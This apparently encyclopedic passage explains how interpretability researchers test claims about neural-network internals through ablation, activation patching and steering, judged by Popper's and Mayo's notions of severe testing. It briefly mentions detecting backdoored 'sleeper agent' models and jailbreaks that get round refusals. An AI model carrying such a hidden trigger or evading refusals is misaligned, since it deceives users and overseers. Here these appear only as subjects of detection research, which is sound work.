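# Severe Testing of Neural Network Interpretations by Intervention

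## Interpretations, interventions and what counts as confirmation

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks produce their outputs by examining the computations inside them. Its findings, called interpretations, are claims about what a part of a network represents or computes, such as that a layer represents the city a landmark is in, or that a group of components together adds two numbers. Researchers commonly support an interpretation with an intervention, in which they deliberately change the network's internal state while it runs and observe how the output responds. If the output changes as the interpretation implies, the interpretation passes the test, but how strongly this supports it depends on what else could have produced the same change.

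### The parts of a network

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. It then gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The numbers that the network computes along the way are its activations. They change with the input, whereas the network's weights are fixed after training.

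At each token position the layers share one running list of numbers, the residual stream. A layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention module has made its addition (they leave out a rescaling step). Since every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the starting values plus everything the components have written so far. This is what makes it practical to single out one component's contribution and remove or replace it.

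The attention module in the formula consists of several attention heads running in parallel, each of which moves information from some token positions to others. The other term, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the information at each position separately. Its individual units are called neurons.

A stream of $d$ numbers is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space. Many researchers work on the hypothesis that at least some concepts correspond to directions. Under this hypothesis, how far the activations extend along a direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activations shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. Researchers turned to directions because single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

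Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are widely used to find such directions. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations, $h \approx Dz$, from a large dictionary $D$ of directions, with only a few of the coefficients in $z$ above zero for any one input. Each dictionary entry is a feature; *LangFIR* (2026), a study of how models encode languages, uses the word for the direction itself. A person or another model labels each feature after reading the texts on which it is most active, so the label is already an interpretation. SAE features are also not clearly closer to the network's true units than neurons are. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, found them no better than neurons for locating the variables a model uses in a task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found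 that MLP neurons describe a model's computation just as sparsely as SAE features do.

A circuit is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, that jointly produce some behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, so that given A B C A B, it predicts C. One attention head writes information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C carries information about the first B. A head in a later layer uses that information to find C and predict it again.

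### Three interventions on one pair of sentences

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which can illustrate all three main interventions. A competent model continues with "Rome" and "Paris". Say a researcher believes that the output of one MLP, at the position of the landmark's name, encodes which city the landmark is in. The researcher tracks the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Suppose this difference is −4 on the Colosseum prompt and +4 on the Louvre prompt (both figures are invented).

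Ablation removes the component's contribution. The researcher runs the Colosseum prompt and replaces the MLP's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda find the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning in the network. If the interpretation is right, ablation removes the information that identifies the city, so "Rome" should lose its lead. The interpretation passes if the difference rises from −4 towards zero.

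Activation patching replaces the contribution with one from another run. The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the MLP's output, then runs the Colosseum prompt and writes the saved output in at the same place, letting the rest of the computation proceed normally. A pass is a shift towards "Paris". Barez and colleagues give a common way to put the shift on a scale:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{Colosseum}}}{m_{\text{Louvre}} - m_{\text{Colosseum}}},$$

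where $m$ is the logit difference. If the patched run gives +2, recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. A value near 1 means that the patch alone moved the model almost all the way to its Louvre answer, and a value near 0 means that it hardly mattered. The ratio can also fall outside this range.

The choice of the second prompt determines what a patch varies. Here both sentences are in English and state a location, but they name different landmarks, so the patch varies the landmark and what follows from it. Ablation offers no such choice, since it disturbs everything the MLP's output carries, which may include the language of the sentence or the fact that it concerns a place. To trace the language, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro". They also distinguish exploratory patching, which sweeps through layers and positions to find out where to look, from confirmatory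 patching, which checks a hypothesis the researcher already holds. An exploratory sweep doesn't test a hypothesis, because the researcher hasn't yet made a prediction.

Steering adds a direction and leaves the rest of the state in place. To make one for this example, the researcher averages the MLP's output over many prompts about landmarks in Paris, does the same for landmarks in Rome, and subtracts the Rome average from the Paris average. This gives a vector $v$. During a run on the Colosseum prompt, the intervention is

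$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v,$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength. A pass is again a rise of "Paris" over "Rome". Steering usually acts on the residual stream, but an MLP's output goes into the stream by addition, so adding $v$ to one adds it to the other. With only the two original prompts and $\alpha = 1$, steering would be the same operation as patching: the Colosseum state plus the difference between the two states is the Louvre state. Averaging over many prompts and choosing $\alpha$ freely are what separate them, and the resulting state need not be one that any prompt would produce.

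*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes ablation, patching and steering in one formal language. A network is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from the others. Ablation and patching are hard interventions, which replace a mechanism with a constant. Steering requires a more general kind of intervention, which takes the old mechanism and returns a modified one, because the new value still depends on what the network would have computed without steering.

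### From decoding to intervening

Before interventions became standard, researchers mostly studied what information they could read out of a network. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property of the input from a layer's activations. If a probe can distinguish Paris landmarks from Rome landmarks using the activations at layer 10, then layer 10 contains information about the city. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers using probes found that models encode many properties, from parts of speech to sentence length.

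One doubt about these results was that a flexible enough classifier may succeed through its own capacity to learn, regardless of what the activations encode. Hewitt and Liang addressed this in 2019 with control tasks. They gave the inputs random labels, trained the same kind of probe on them, and counted only the real task's accuracy above this baseline. But a probe can beat the baseline without showing that the model uses the information the probe has found, an issue that Belinkov (2021) put at the centre of the debate in *Probing Classifiers*. The probe is separate from the model, and it may detect information left over from earlier processing that no later part of the network uses.

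*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but patching those parts no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching the object parts flipped the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap for SAE features. Removing the features that both the probe and the model's output depended on flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on, or the same number chosen at random. The text stayed coherent, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the flips.

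The remedy was to turn probes into interventions. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, the researcher takes the direction $w$ that a probe has learned and removes the activations' component along it,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and then checks whether the model gets worse at its task. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes this family of methods as a prominent response to the worry about use. If performance drops, something that the model needed lay along that direction. Accuracy on a held-out set could never have shown as much.

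In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. A probe that decoded "Texas" from the activations could not distinguish between these explanations, because a model that relied on the memorised link could still encode the state. The researchers therefore suppressed the features they had labelled "Texas" and activated California features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model answered "Sacramento". If the original answer had depended only on a memorised link, changing the state features should not have changed it. The researchers had settled on their labels before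 measuring the effects, and the agreement between prediction and result made them more confident in their account, which also allows for a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two steps.

Decoding is enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues cite a detector for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. A simple linear readout of the activations separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, with an AUROC (a standard measure of separation) above 99%. Someone who only wants an alarm doesn't need to show that the model uses the direction the detector reads. A claim about how the model works does require that evidence, which an intervention can provide by showing that a state affects the output. Showing that the state represents the city requires further evidence.

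### The "French" direction

Suppose a researcher finds an SAE feature that is active on French text and on hardly anything else, and labels it "French". To test the label, the researcher steers. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) gives the usual recipe, which adds the feature's direction $d$ at every token position:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, z^{\max} d,$$

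where $z^{\max}$ is the feature's highest activation in a body of multilingual text. The prompt is in English. The outcome to measure is the language of the answer, as in *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026), which scores its interventions by identifying the output's language. The model answers in French, and the label has passed.

The direction might represent the language of the text so far. Adding it would then put the later layers in the state that a French prompt would have produced, and the model would continue in French as it does after French text. Alternatively, the direction might raise the logits of French words without representing the language of the prompt. Both accounts predict the French output that the researcher saw.

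Models contain components of both kinds. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found features in the first layers that detect the language of the context, such as one for an opening quotation mark in French, and features in later layers that promote a particular word in a particular language. When they replaced the early features with their counterparts for another language, the language of the output changed. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports the same kind of change after intervening on a small set of language features in the final layers. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* identifies neurons that help a model keep track of the language it should answer in, which is a third thing a "French" direction might represent.

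If this direction represents the language of the context, a company could monitor it to detect when its model is reading French. But if the direction only promotes French words, the monitor would miss a French letter that the model was translating into English.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, construct a similar case using translation into Spanish, where the word for "the" depends on gender. In their toy data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el" could be responding to "doctor", which would be a bias, or to "male", which would be correct grammar. No example in the data distinguishes the two explanations.

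Repeating the French experiment on a thousand more English prompts could show that the result is very reliable, but it would not give the researcher more reason to prefer one account to the other if both predict French every time. An intervention supports an interpretation only to the extent that the result would probably have been different if the interpretation were wrong. Philosophers of science call this requirement severity.

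## What makes a test severe

The term comes from Karl Popper, who held that scientists learn by proposing bold conjectures and trying to refute them. He distrusted theories that are easy to confirm. He complained that a follower of Freud or Adler could explain equally well why a man jumped into the water to save a child and why he failed to save her, so no behaviour would count against either theory. By contrast, Einstein's theory of general relativity predicted that the Sun would bend starlight about twice as much as Newtonian physics suggested, and astronomers' photographs of the 1919 eclipse could have contradicted that prediction.

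### Popper's measure

Popper also proposed a way to measure severity. Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, gives it as a ratio, which in today's notation is

$$\text{severity} = \frac{P(e \mid h, b)}{P(e \mid b)},$$

where $e$ is the evidence, $h$ is the hypothesis and $b$ is the background knowledge that everyone accepts for the duration of the test. A test is severe if the evidence is much more probable given the hypothesis than it is on the background knowledge alone. Popper wanted $P(e \mid b)$ to be well below ½, so that the prediction would surprise anyone who didn't hold the hypothesis.

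By this measure, the Dallas experiment is a much more severe test than the French one. Suppose the two-step account gives "Sacramento" a probability of 0.9 after researchers replace Texas features with California ones, while someone who knew only that the researchers were about to disturb some features would give it 0.02 (all these probabilities are invented). The ratio is 45. In the French experiment, someone who knew only that the researcher had chosen a feature active on French text might already expect a French answer with probability 0.8. If the label "represents the language of the context" raises this to 0.9, the ratio is about 1.1.

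Popper also required that the evidence come from a sincere attempt to refute the hypothesis, though he admitted he couldn't fully formalise this requirement. He meant it as a rule for designing tests, whatever the researcher's state of mind. In particular, a researcher should look for a crucial test, one in which an accepted rival theory predicts a different result. The French experiment fails this requirement too, since both accounts of the direction predict a French answer.

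Popper's ratio depends only on the statements $e$, $h$ and $b$, not on how the researcher came by them. Suppose a researcher tests the labels of 40 directions by steering with each one, and reports only the label that passed. If all 40 labels are wrong, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or about 87%. The ratio for the reported label is the same as if the researcher had tested no others. Rubin explains that Popper left such problems to the criticism of other scientists, but the philosopher Deborah Mayo thinks the definition of severity should account for them.

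### Mayo's two principles

Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, starts from a weak principle that she expects everyone to accept. Agreement with a claim is poor evidence for it if the method was practically certain to produce that agreement and had little or no ability to find flaws in the claim. She illustrates this with a Texan who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a bull's-eye around the tightest cluster of holes. The holes are close together, but this has no bearing on whether he can shoot.

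Researchers at Duke University built a model to predict which chemotherapy would suit a given tumour, and more than 100 patients signed up for trials that used it. A student had warned that the developers kept only the samples that fitted the model best and dropped over half of the originals. When Baggerly and Coombes, at another cancer centre, kept the training and test data properly apart, the predictions were no better than chance. The developers' own check was very unlikely to reveal this because they had removed the cases that would have shown it.

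Mayo's strong principle, the positive counterpart, is that passing a test is evidence for a claim if the test was highly capable of finding a flaw and found none. Mayo (2004) had earlier made the same point about errors, that a result indicates an error is absent if the test didn't detect it but very probably would have if it had been present.

She illustrates the strong principle with her own weight. Before a trip to Britain, she weighs herself on three scales, and all three register an extra 3 pounds when she picks up three one-pound books. After the trip, all three show a gain of 4 to 5 pounds, and they still weigh the books correctly. It would be a strange coincidence if the scales were accurate for the books but all erred in the same direction on her weight. Because the books' weight is known, they show that the scales can detect a difference of the relevant size.

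Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, turn the strong principle into two conditions. A claim passes a severe test if

- (S-1) the data agree with the claim, and
- (S-2) with very high probability, the test would have produced a result that agrees less well with the claim if the claim were false.

They compare this to a difficult exam. A high score is good evidence that a student has mastered the material if a student who hadn't would almost never score as high. We should trust the inference because of what the score indicates about this student. An examiner who followed the same rule for years would also seldom be wrong, which is useful to know about the rule but isn't the reason to trust the inference.

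Severity in this sense depends on the test, the result and the claim together, so the same result can support one claim well and another badly. In the French experiment, the claim "adding this direction makes the model answer in French" can pass severely, because the model would very probably have continued in English if the claim were false. The claim "this direction represents the language of the context" meets S-1 but fails S-2. S-2 also covers the case of the researcher who tried 40 directions, because it applies to everything the researcher did to obtain the result, including the search. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, is one safeguard against such searches.

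### A worked example

For claims about the size of an effect, researchers can calculate severity as a number. Suppose a researcher ablates an MLP in a model that answers questions about landmarks. For each of 100 prompts, they sample many answers with and without the ablation and record how far the percentage of correct answers falls. The average fall is 2 points, with a standard deviation of 10 points across prompts.

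Let $\mu$ be the average fall over all prompts of this kind, and $\bar{x}$ the average in the sample. For the claim that the true fall exceeds some value $m$, the formula is

$$\mathrm{SEV}(\mu > m) = P(\bar{X} \le \bar{x};\ \mu = m).$$

This is the probability of seeing a fall no larger than the observed one if the true fall were exactly $m$. The value $m$ is the hardest case for the test because a smaller true fall would make a result as large as the observed one even less likely.

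The average of 100 prompts has a standard error of $10/\sqrt{100} = 1$ point. If we treat the average as normally distributed, the severity is $\Phi\big((2 - m)/1\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table also gives the figures for an experiment with 10,000 prompts and the same average fall, where the standard error is 0.1.

| Claim about the true fall | Severity, 100 prompts | Severity, 10,000 prompts |
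|---|---|---|
| above 0 points | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| above 1 point | 0.84 | above 0.999 |
| above 2 points | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| above 3 points | 0.16 | below 0.001 |

With 100 prompts, there is good evidence that ablation lowers accuracy and moderate evidence that it does so by more than 1 point. There is no good evidence for a fall of more than 2 points, because a true fall of exactly 2 would produce a smaller fall than the one observed half the time. The same data are also good evidence that the true fall is at most 4 points. That claim passes with severity 0.98, since the severity of "at most $m$" is 1 minus the severity of "above $m$".

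Severity differs from statistical power, which is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. If the researcher counts any average above 1.96 points as a detection, this experiment has an 85% chance of detecting a true fall of 3 points. But a detection does not justify concluding that the fall is at least 3 points, because that claim has a severity of only 0.16. Mayo and Spanos point out that the more easily a test detects an effect of some size, the less a detection alone supports the claim that the effect is that large.

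These figures hold only if the prompts are independent. If the 100 prompts are rewordings of ten, and the rewordings of each prompt all behave alike, the researcher has only ten observations. The standard error then rises to about 3.2 points, and the severity of "above 0" drops from 0.98 to 0.74. Mayo calls checking such assumptions "auditing" and treats a result as provisional until someone has done it.

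A fixed pass mark for severity also has a drawback, according to *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, a technical critique. It keeps severity from converging on the right answer as data accumulate. For instance, if the true fall is exactly 1 point, the claim that the fall is above 1 point is false, yet its severity will exceed 0.95 in one experiment out of twenty, whether the researcher uses 100 prompts or a million. The remedy is to raise the pass mark as the sample grows.

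### Why accuracy fell

The numbers in the table don't show why accuracy fell. It would fall if the MLP encoded which city a landmark is in, which may be the researcher's interpretation. It would also fall if the MLP encoded only that the sentence is about a place, and the later layers needed this to answer with a city. A third possibility is that the MLP encoded nothing relevant, and the replacement value put the later layers into a state that never occurred in training. Going from 100 prompts to 10,000 raises the severity of "above 1 point" from 0.84 to nearly 1, but it doesn't help distinguish between these explanations.

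The statistical claim is that ablation lowers accuracy by more than some amount. The mechanistic claim is that it does so because the MLP encodes the city. The statistical claim can pass with a severity of 0.999 even if the experiment had little chance of showing the mechanistic claim to be false.

In an example from Mayo and Spanos, a study shows convincingly that a group's average blood lead concentration is above a reference value, but this doesn't establish where the lead came from. The gap between finding an association and knowing its cause can last a long time, as it did with hormone replacement therapy. Observational studies repeatedly found less heart disease among women who took hormones, and some doctors thought it unethical to give women a placebo. When researchers finally ran a large randomised trial, they found that the treatment increased the risk. The women who had chosen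 hormones were healthier, better educated and less often obese to begin with. The association was real and replicable, and more studies of the same kind would only have reproduced the bias.

The psychologist Paul Meehl complained for decades that his colleagues treated rejecting a null hypothesis (the hypothesis of no effect) as support for whatever theory had led them to expect an effect. Mayo agrees that this inference is illegitimate, except when the experiment would not regularly produce the effect if the research claim were false. R. A. Fisher's fertiliser trials came close to meeting this condition. A well-run trial would not keep finding higher yields on the treated plots unless the fertiliser raised yields, so a statistical difference was very nearly evidence of a cause.

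For the ablated MLP, the corresponding condition is that accuracy would regularly fall only if the MLP encoded the city. To conclude from the measured drop that the MLP encodes the city, a researcher has to defend this condition with different interventions, controls or prompts.

### Endless ways of being wrong

S-2 refers to what would happen "if the claim were false". For the size of the fall, this has a definite meaning, because the claim "above 1" is false exactly when the true fall is 1 or less. A mechanistic claim can be false in endlessly many ways. If $A_1, A_2, \ldots$ are all the rivals, the probability of a pass given that the interpretation is false is

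$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{false}) = \sum_i P(\text{pass} \mid A_i)\, P(A_i \mid \text{false}).$$

To calculate this, the researcher would need the complete list of rivals and a probability for each. The catch-all hypothesis is philosophers' name for the claim that some unspecified rival on this list is true. Critics object that this hypothesis gives no definite probability to any result, and that S-2 therefore has no definite value outside simple statistical models.

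Mayo answers that scientists break a large question into local ones and check for one specific error at a time, rather than testing a theory against the catch-all. She illustrates this with kuru, a fatal brain disease among the Fore people of New Guinea. Biologists believed that every infectious agent contains nucleic acid, as viruses and bacteria do, but Stanley Prusiner's infectious preparations seemed to contain only protein. Ultraviolet light, boiling and hospital disinfectants destroy viruses and bacteria, so at least one of them should have worked if the agent contained nucleic acid. None of them eradicated it, whereas substances that destroy proteins deactivated it. This tested one claim severely without requiring anyone to list all possible theories of infection.

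For the French direction, the local question is whether the result could have occurred merely because the direction raises the logits of French words. If that were the case, a French answer would have a definite probability, which researchers can try to estimate. An intervention therefore has a separate false pass rate for each stated way in which the interpretation might be wrong, and a test with a low rate for one error may have a high rate for another.

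Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, whose criticism Rubin reports, think that this piecemeal approach undermines itself. If a theory passes only when all of its local claims pass, it would seem to become less credible with each claim that passes, because the probability that all the claims are true is never higher than the probability of any single one. Rubin notes that this argument treats severity as a matter of likelihoods, and that error probabilities behave differently. When an interpretation makes three claims, and each is tested in a way that a false claim would pass 5% of the time, an interpretation with one false claim has at most a 5% chance of passing all three tests. Adding further tests can't raise that figure. However, a larger interpretation can be wrong in more ways, so a single weak test among the three can leave the whole interpretation in doubt.

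A harder problem is that researchers can only test for errors they have thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. He argues from the history of science that even the best scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fit their evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted. Neural network research probably has the same problem, since the field is young and nobody designed the networks in detail. For example, a researcher who has shown that the French direction doesn't simply promote French words might conclude that it represents the language of the context, without considering that it might represent the language the model should answer in.

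Cella and Martin (2023) argue in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* that standard statistical tests can show that data are incompatible with a hypothesis, but provide no proper way to express that data support one, and that Mayo's addition doesn't provide it either. When statistical hypotheses together cover every possibility, the gap between ruling out one hypothesis and supporting another is fairly small, because evidence that the fall is not 1 point or less is evidence that it is above 1. The gap can be large for mechanisms, because ruling out two rivals to an interpretation still leaves any that nobody has thought of.

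Part of Mayo's reply still holds, because some tests exclude a whole class of rivals without anyone having to name its members. When treatments failed to eradicate the kuru agent, this counted against any nucleic acid vulnerable to them, including that of undiscovered viruses. Similarly, if patching in the MLP's output from the Louvre prompt changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", this excludes every account on which that output doesn't affect the answer. A very large class of accounts remains, including most accounts of what the output represents. Mayo therefore asks researchers to report what they have probed poorly as well as what has passed. This doesn't solve Stanford's problem, but it keeps researchers from claiming to have ruled out errors that their tests couldn't have found.

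### The Bayesian alternative

Many statisticians and philosophers would say that severity is a roundabout version of something simpler. On the Bayesian view, a researcher starts with a prior probability that the interpretation is right, and updates it by the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}.$$

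Suppose an interpretation would pass either of two tests with probability 0.9 if it were right, and that it could be wrong in only one way. If it were wrong, it would pass the weak test with probability 0.6 and the strong test with probability 0.05. When the only possible results are pass and fail, the severity of a pass is 1 minus the false pass rate, which is 0.4 for the weak test and 0.95 for the strong one.

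| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a pass if wrong | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Severity of a pass | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 18 |
| Probability right after a pass, from a prior of 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Probability right after a pass, from a prior of 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.67 |

Both approaches rank the tests in the same order for the same reason, but they can give different results in two ways. The first arises with tests that even a correct interpretation would usually fail. If the pass probability is 0.06 when the interpretation is right and 0.05 when it is wrong, S-2 by itself gives a pass a severity of 0.95, but the likelihood ratio is only 1.2. Mayo has to use S-1 to exclude this case, on the grounds that a result so improbable under the interpretation doesn't agree with it. The Bayesian formula handles the case without an extra condition, which is an advantage.

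The second difference is the prior. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 automatically generated feature labels are right. With the strong test, 9 of the correct labels will pass on average, and so will about 50 of the 990 wrong ones. Only about 15% of the labels that pass will be right, even though each passed with severity 0.95. Mayo accepts that error rates across many cases matter for screening, such as choosing which particle collisions to record, but she denies that they measure how well the evidence supports a particular claim. But the 15% is relevant to someone deciding whether to rely on one of the labels that passed, and severity doesn't provide it.

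Mayo's own complaint about priors is that they are too easy to adjust. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie with the hypothesis or with one of the assumptions behind the test, as the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out. If steering with the French direction has no effect, the label may be wrong, or the steering strength may have been too low. Researchers can then blame either one, depending on the prior they gave the label. Mayo wants them to find out which was at fault, for example by checking whether the same strength works for a direction whose effect is already known.

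Priors do not avoid the catch-all hypothesis either. Machete (2026) quotes the statistician David Sprott's remark in *Statistical Significance Revisited* that Bayes's theorem requires all the hypotheses in advance, so a new one necessarily has a prior of zero. A Bayesian can set aside some probability for "something else", but must then say how probable a pass would be if something else were true. Mayo's critics said nobody could supply that number.

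In the ablation example, the two sides can agree on the numbers. A Bayesian who starts out regarding every size of fall as equally likely will give the claim that the fall is above 1 point a probability of 0.84, which is also the claim's severity. But the two sides disagree sharply when the Bayesian gives special weight to there being no effect. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, recalls a standard case with 16,818 observations and a result 1.96 standard errors from zero. A conventional test rejects "no effect" at the 5% level, while a Bayesian who began with even odds between no effect and a wide spread of possible effects is now 95% sure that there is no effect.

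With the ablation's standard deviation of 10, that result would be an average fall of about 0.15 points. The claim that the average fall is above 0 would have a severity of 0.975, but the severity of the claim that it is above 1 would be practically zero, so a severe tester wouldn't claim that the MLP matters much either. Robert objects that this answer depends on someone deciding how large a difference is worth caring about. It does, but his alternative also requires a choice, because the Bayes factor (the likelihood ratio averaged over the possible effects) depends on which effects the researcher thought plausible beforehand. Robert says that needing a realistic model of the alternative is either a strength or a weakness, depending on one's view of Bayesian statistics.

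The two approaches differ less in practice than in philosophy when applied to interpretations of neural networks. Both require an estimate of how probable it is that the interpretation would pass the test if it were wrong, and a researcher who has no idea whether that probability is 0.6 or 0.05 can't use either approach.

### From models of cognition to interpretability

Severe testing came to neural networks through psychology and neuroscience. In 2023, Bowers and colleagues applied it to evaluating models of human cognition and argued that it extends to artificial intelligence. These models need severe tests because different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour. A network that separates pictures of animals from pictures of objects may have formed an abstract representation of animals, as a person might, or it may rely on the backgrounds where animals usually appear. Ordinary test pictures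 won't distinguish these strategies because both succeed on them.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to claims about the insides of networks in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. They think interpretability researchers should ask how likely their method would be to reveal that a supposed mechanism is absent. This is S-2 applied to the claim that the mechanism is present.

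Vilas and colleagues' running example is how a language model recalls facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. One hypothesis is that MLPs in the middle layers work as a lookup table at the tokens that name the subject. It implies that some of the vectors in an MLP's first weight matrix respond strongly to those tokens, and that the matching vectors in the second matrix promote words related to the subject. At a minimum, Vilas and colleagues want such predictions to differ from what one would expect of an untrained model. They also want researchers to check whether another plausible mechanism would lead to the same predictions. The second demand is much harder to meet. An untrained network hasn't learned any facts, so almost any account of a trained one will satisfy the first.

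Severe testing also requires testing the methods themselves on systems whose design is already known. These tests would serve the same purpose as Mayo's weighing of books of known weight to check her scales. For the French direction, a researcher could average the output weights of common French words and add the resulting vector after the last layer, where it can only raise or lower the logits of words. If the model then answers in French, a French answer is not enough to show that a direction represents the language of the context.

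## Stating the claim and listing its rivals

A test can be severe only if some result would count against the claim. "This MLP handles geography" rules out almost nothing, because it fits whether ablating the MLP spoils the model's answers about landmarks or only its answers about rivers. A researcher could instead write: "On prompts of the form 'The [landmark] is in', the layer-10 MLP writes the landmark's city into the residual stream at the last token of the landmark's name, and later layers use it to choose the answer."

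This version names a component, a position and a set of prompts, and it rules out certain results. Patching in the MLP's output from a prompt about the Louvre should change "Rome" to "Paris". Patching it in from a prompt about the Trevi Fountain should leave "Rome" in place, because the fountain is also in Rome. The researcher should also decide beforehand how large a shift counts as a pass, since changing almost any component moves the logits a little. They might require a recovery of at least 0.5 on four out of five pairs of landmarks.

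Lee and colleagues set a similar standard for debugging a model with an interpretation. They ask for a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success and failure. They think many current interpretations fall short, often because intervening on a supposed feature changes several behaviours at once, or works on one input but not on a similar one.

### Five claims about one MLP

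"The MLP represents the city" is still ambiguous. Researchers use such sentences for at least four different claims, and a fifth joins them when somebody wants to steer the model:

- The MLP matters: changing its output changes the answer.
- Its output contains information about the city.
- Later layers use that information to choose the answer.
- The model computes the answer by a particular algorithm. For example, when a prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in, the model first looks up the city and then goes from Rome to Italy.
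- Changing the MLP's output controls the answer: adding a suitable vector makes the model say "Paris".

Different claims have different rivals. Suppose the researcher ablates the MLP and "Rome" loses its lead. The main rival to "the MLP matters" is that any equally large disturbance at that point would have had the same effect. The researcher doesn't have to rule out other accounts of what the MLP's output encodes, because the claim is only that the MLP matters.

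To test the claim about information, the researcher trains a probe to predict the city. A probe changes nothing in the model, so disturbance is no longer a concern. But the probe may have learned the task by itself, or the output may encode the language of the landmark's name, from which the probe can predict the city if every landmark in the sample has a name in the local language.

To show that later layers use the city, the researcher patches in the Louvre output, and the model outputs "Paris". But the later layers may have responded to something else in the patch, such as the country, or the patch may have raised the logit of "Paris" without any later layer using a city.

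The claim about the algorithm is harder to establish. A model that stored "Italy" separately for each Italian landmark would give the same answers as one that worked out the country from the city. Patching in the Louvre output might change "Italy" to "France", but this would also happen if the MLP output contained both the city and the country. To tell these possibilities apart, the researcher would have to change only the city.

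The claim about control can be true even if most of these rivals are too. If adding a vector reliably makes the model output "Paris", it doesn't matter whether the vector represents a city or promotes a word. The claim can still be wrong if the vector works only on the prompts in the experiment, or if it ruins the rest of the text.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make the same separation for sentiment. A feature may predict a text's sentiment, steer the model towards a sentiment, or represent the model's own judgement of sentiment, and each needs a different test. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request. An intervention that changes how often the model refuses shows an effect on the tested prompts, but it doesn't show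 that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state, with every claim, which hypotheses the evidence cannot distinguish.

Researchers often move from one claim to another without noticing. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, a project website on standards of evidence, describes how this usually happens. Patching yields a list of attention heads that matter. The researchers name the heads after what they appear to do, such as "name-movers", and a few sentences later they write that the model computes its answer by moving names. The name is still a hypothesis about the heads' role, since patching established only that the heads were involved. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field, calls this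 kind of error a claim mismatch.

### Seven rivals to consider

The table lists rivals to the claim that later layers use the city from the MLP's output. Some would explain why ablation made "Rome" less likely, and others would explain why patching produced "Paris".

| Rival | What would be true of the model | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Any disturbance of this size would do it | Later layers fail whenever their input is unusual | A random vector of the same length hurts "Rome" as much as ablation does |
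| The part matters for everything | Most tasks depend on this MLP | Ablation also harms arithmetic and grammar |
| It carries a correlated variable | The output encodes the country | A patch from a landmark in Milan leaves "Rome" in place |
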